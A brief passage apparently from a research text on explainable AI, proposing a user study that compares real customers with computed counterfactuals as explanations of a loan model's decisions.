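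None of these experiments compared real and computed counterfactuals at the same distance from the original in a domain that people know. A study could show some loan applicants a real customer who differs from them in two features, and show others an altered application that changes two features by similar amounts but matches no customer. Both groups would predict the model's decisions on new applications. If those who saw real customers predicted better, smaller or fewer changes could not explain the advantage.
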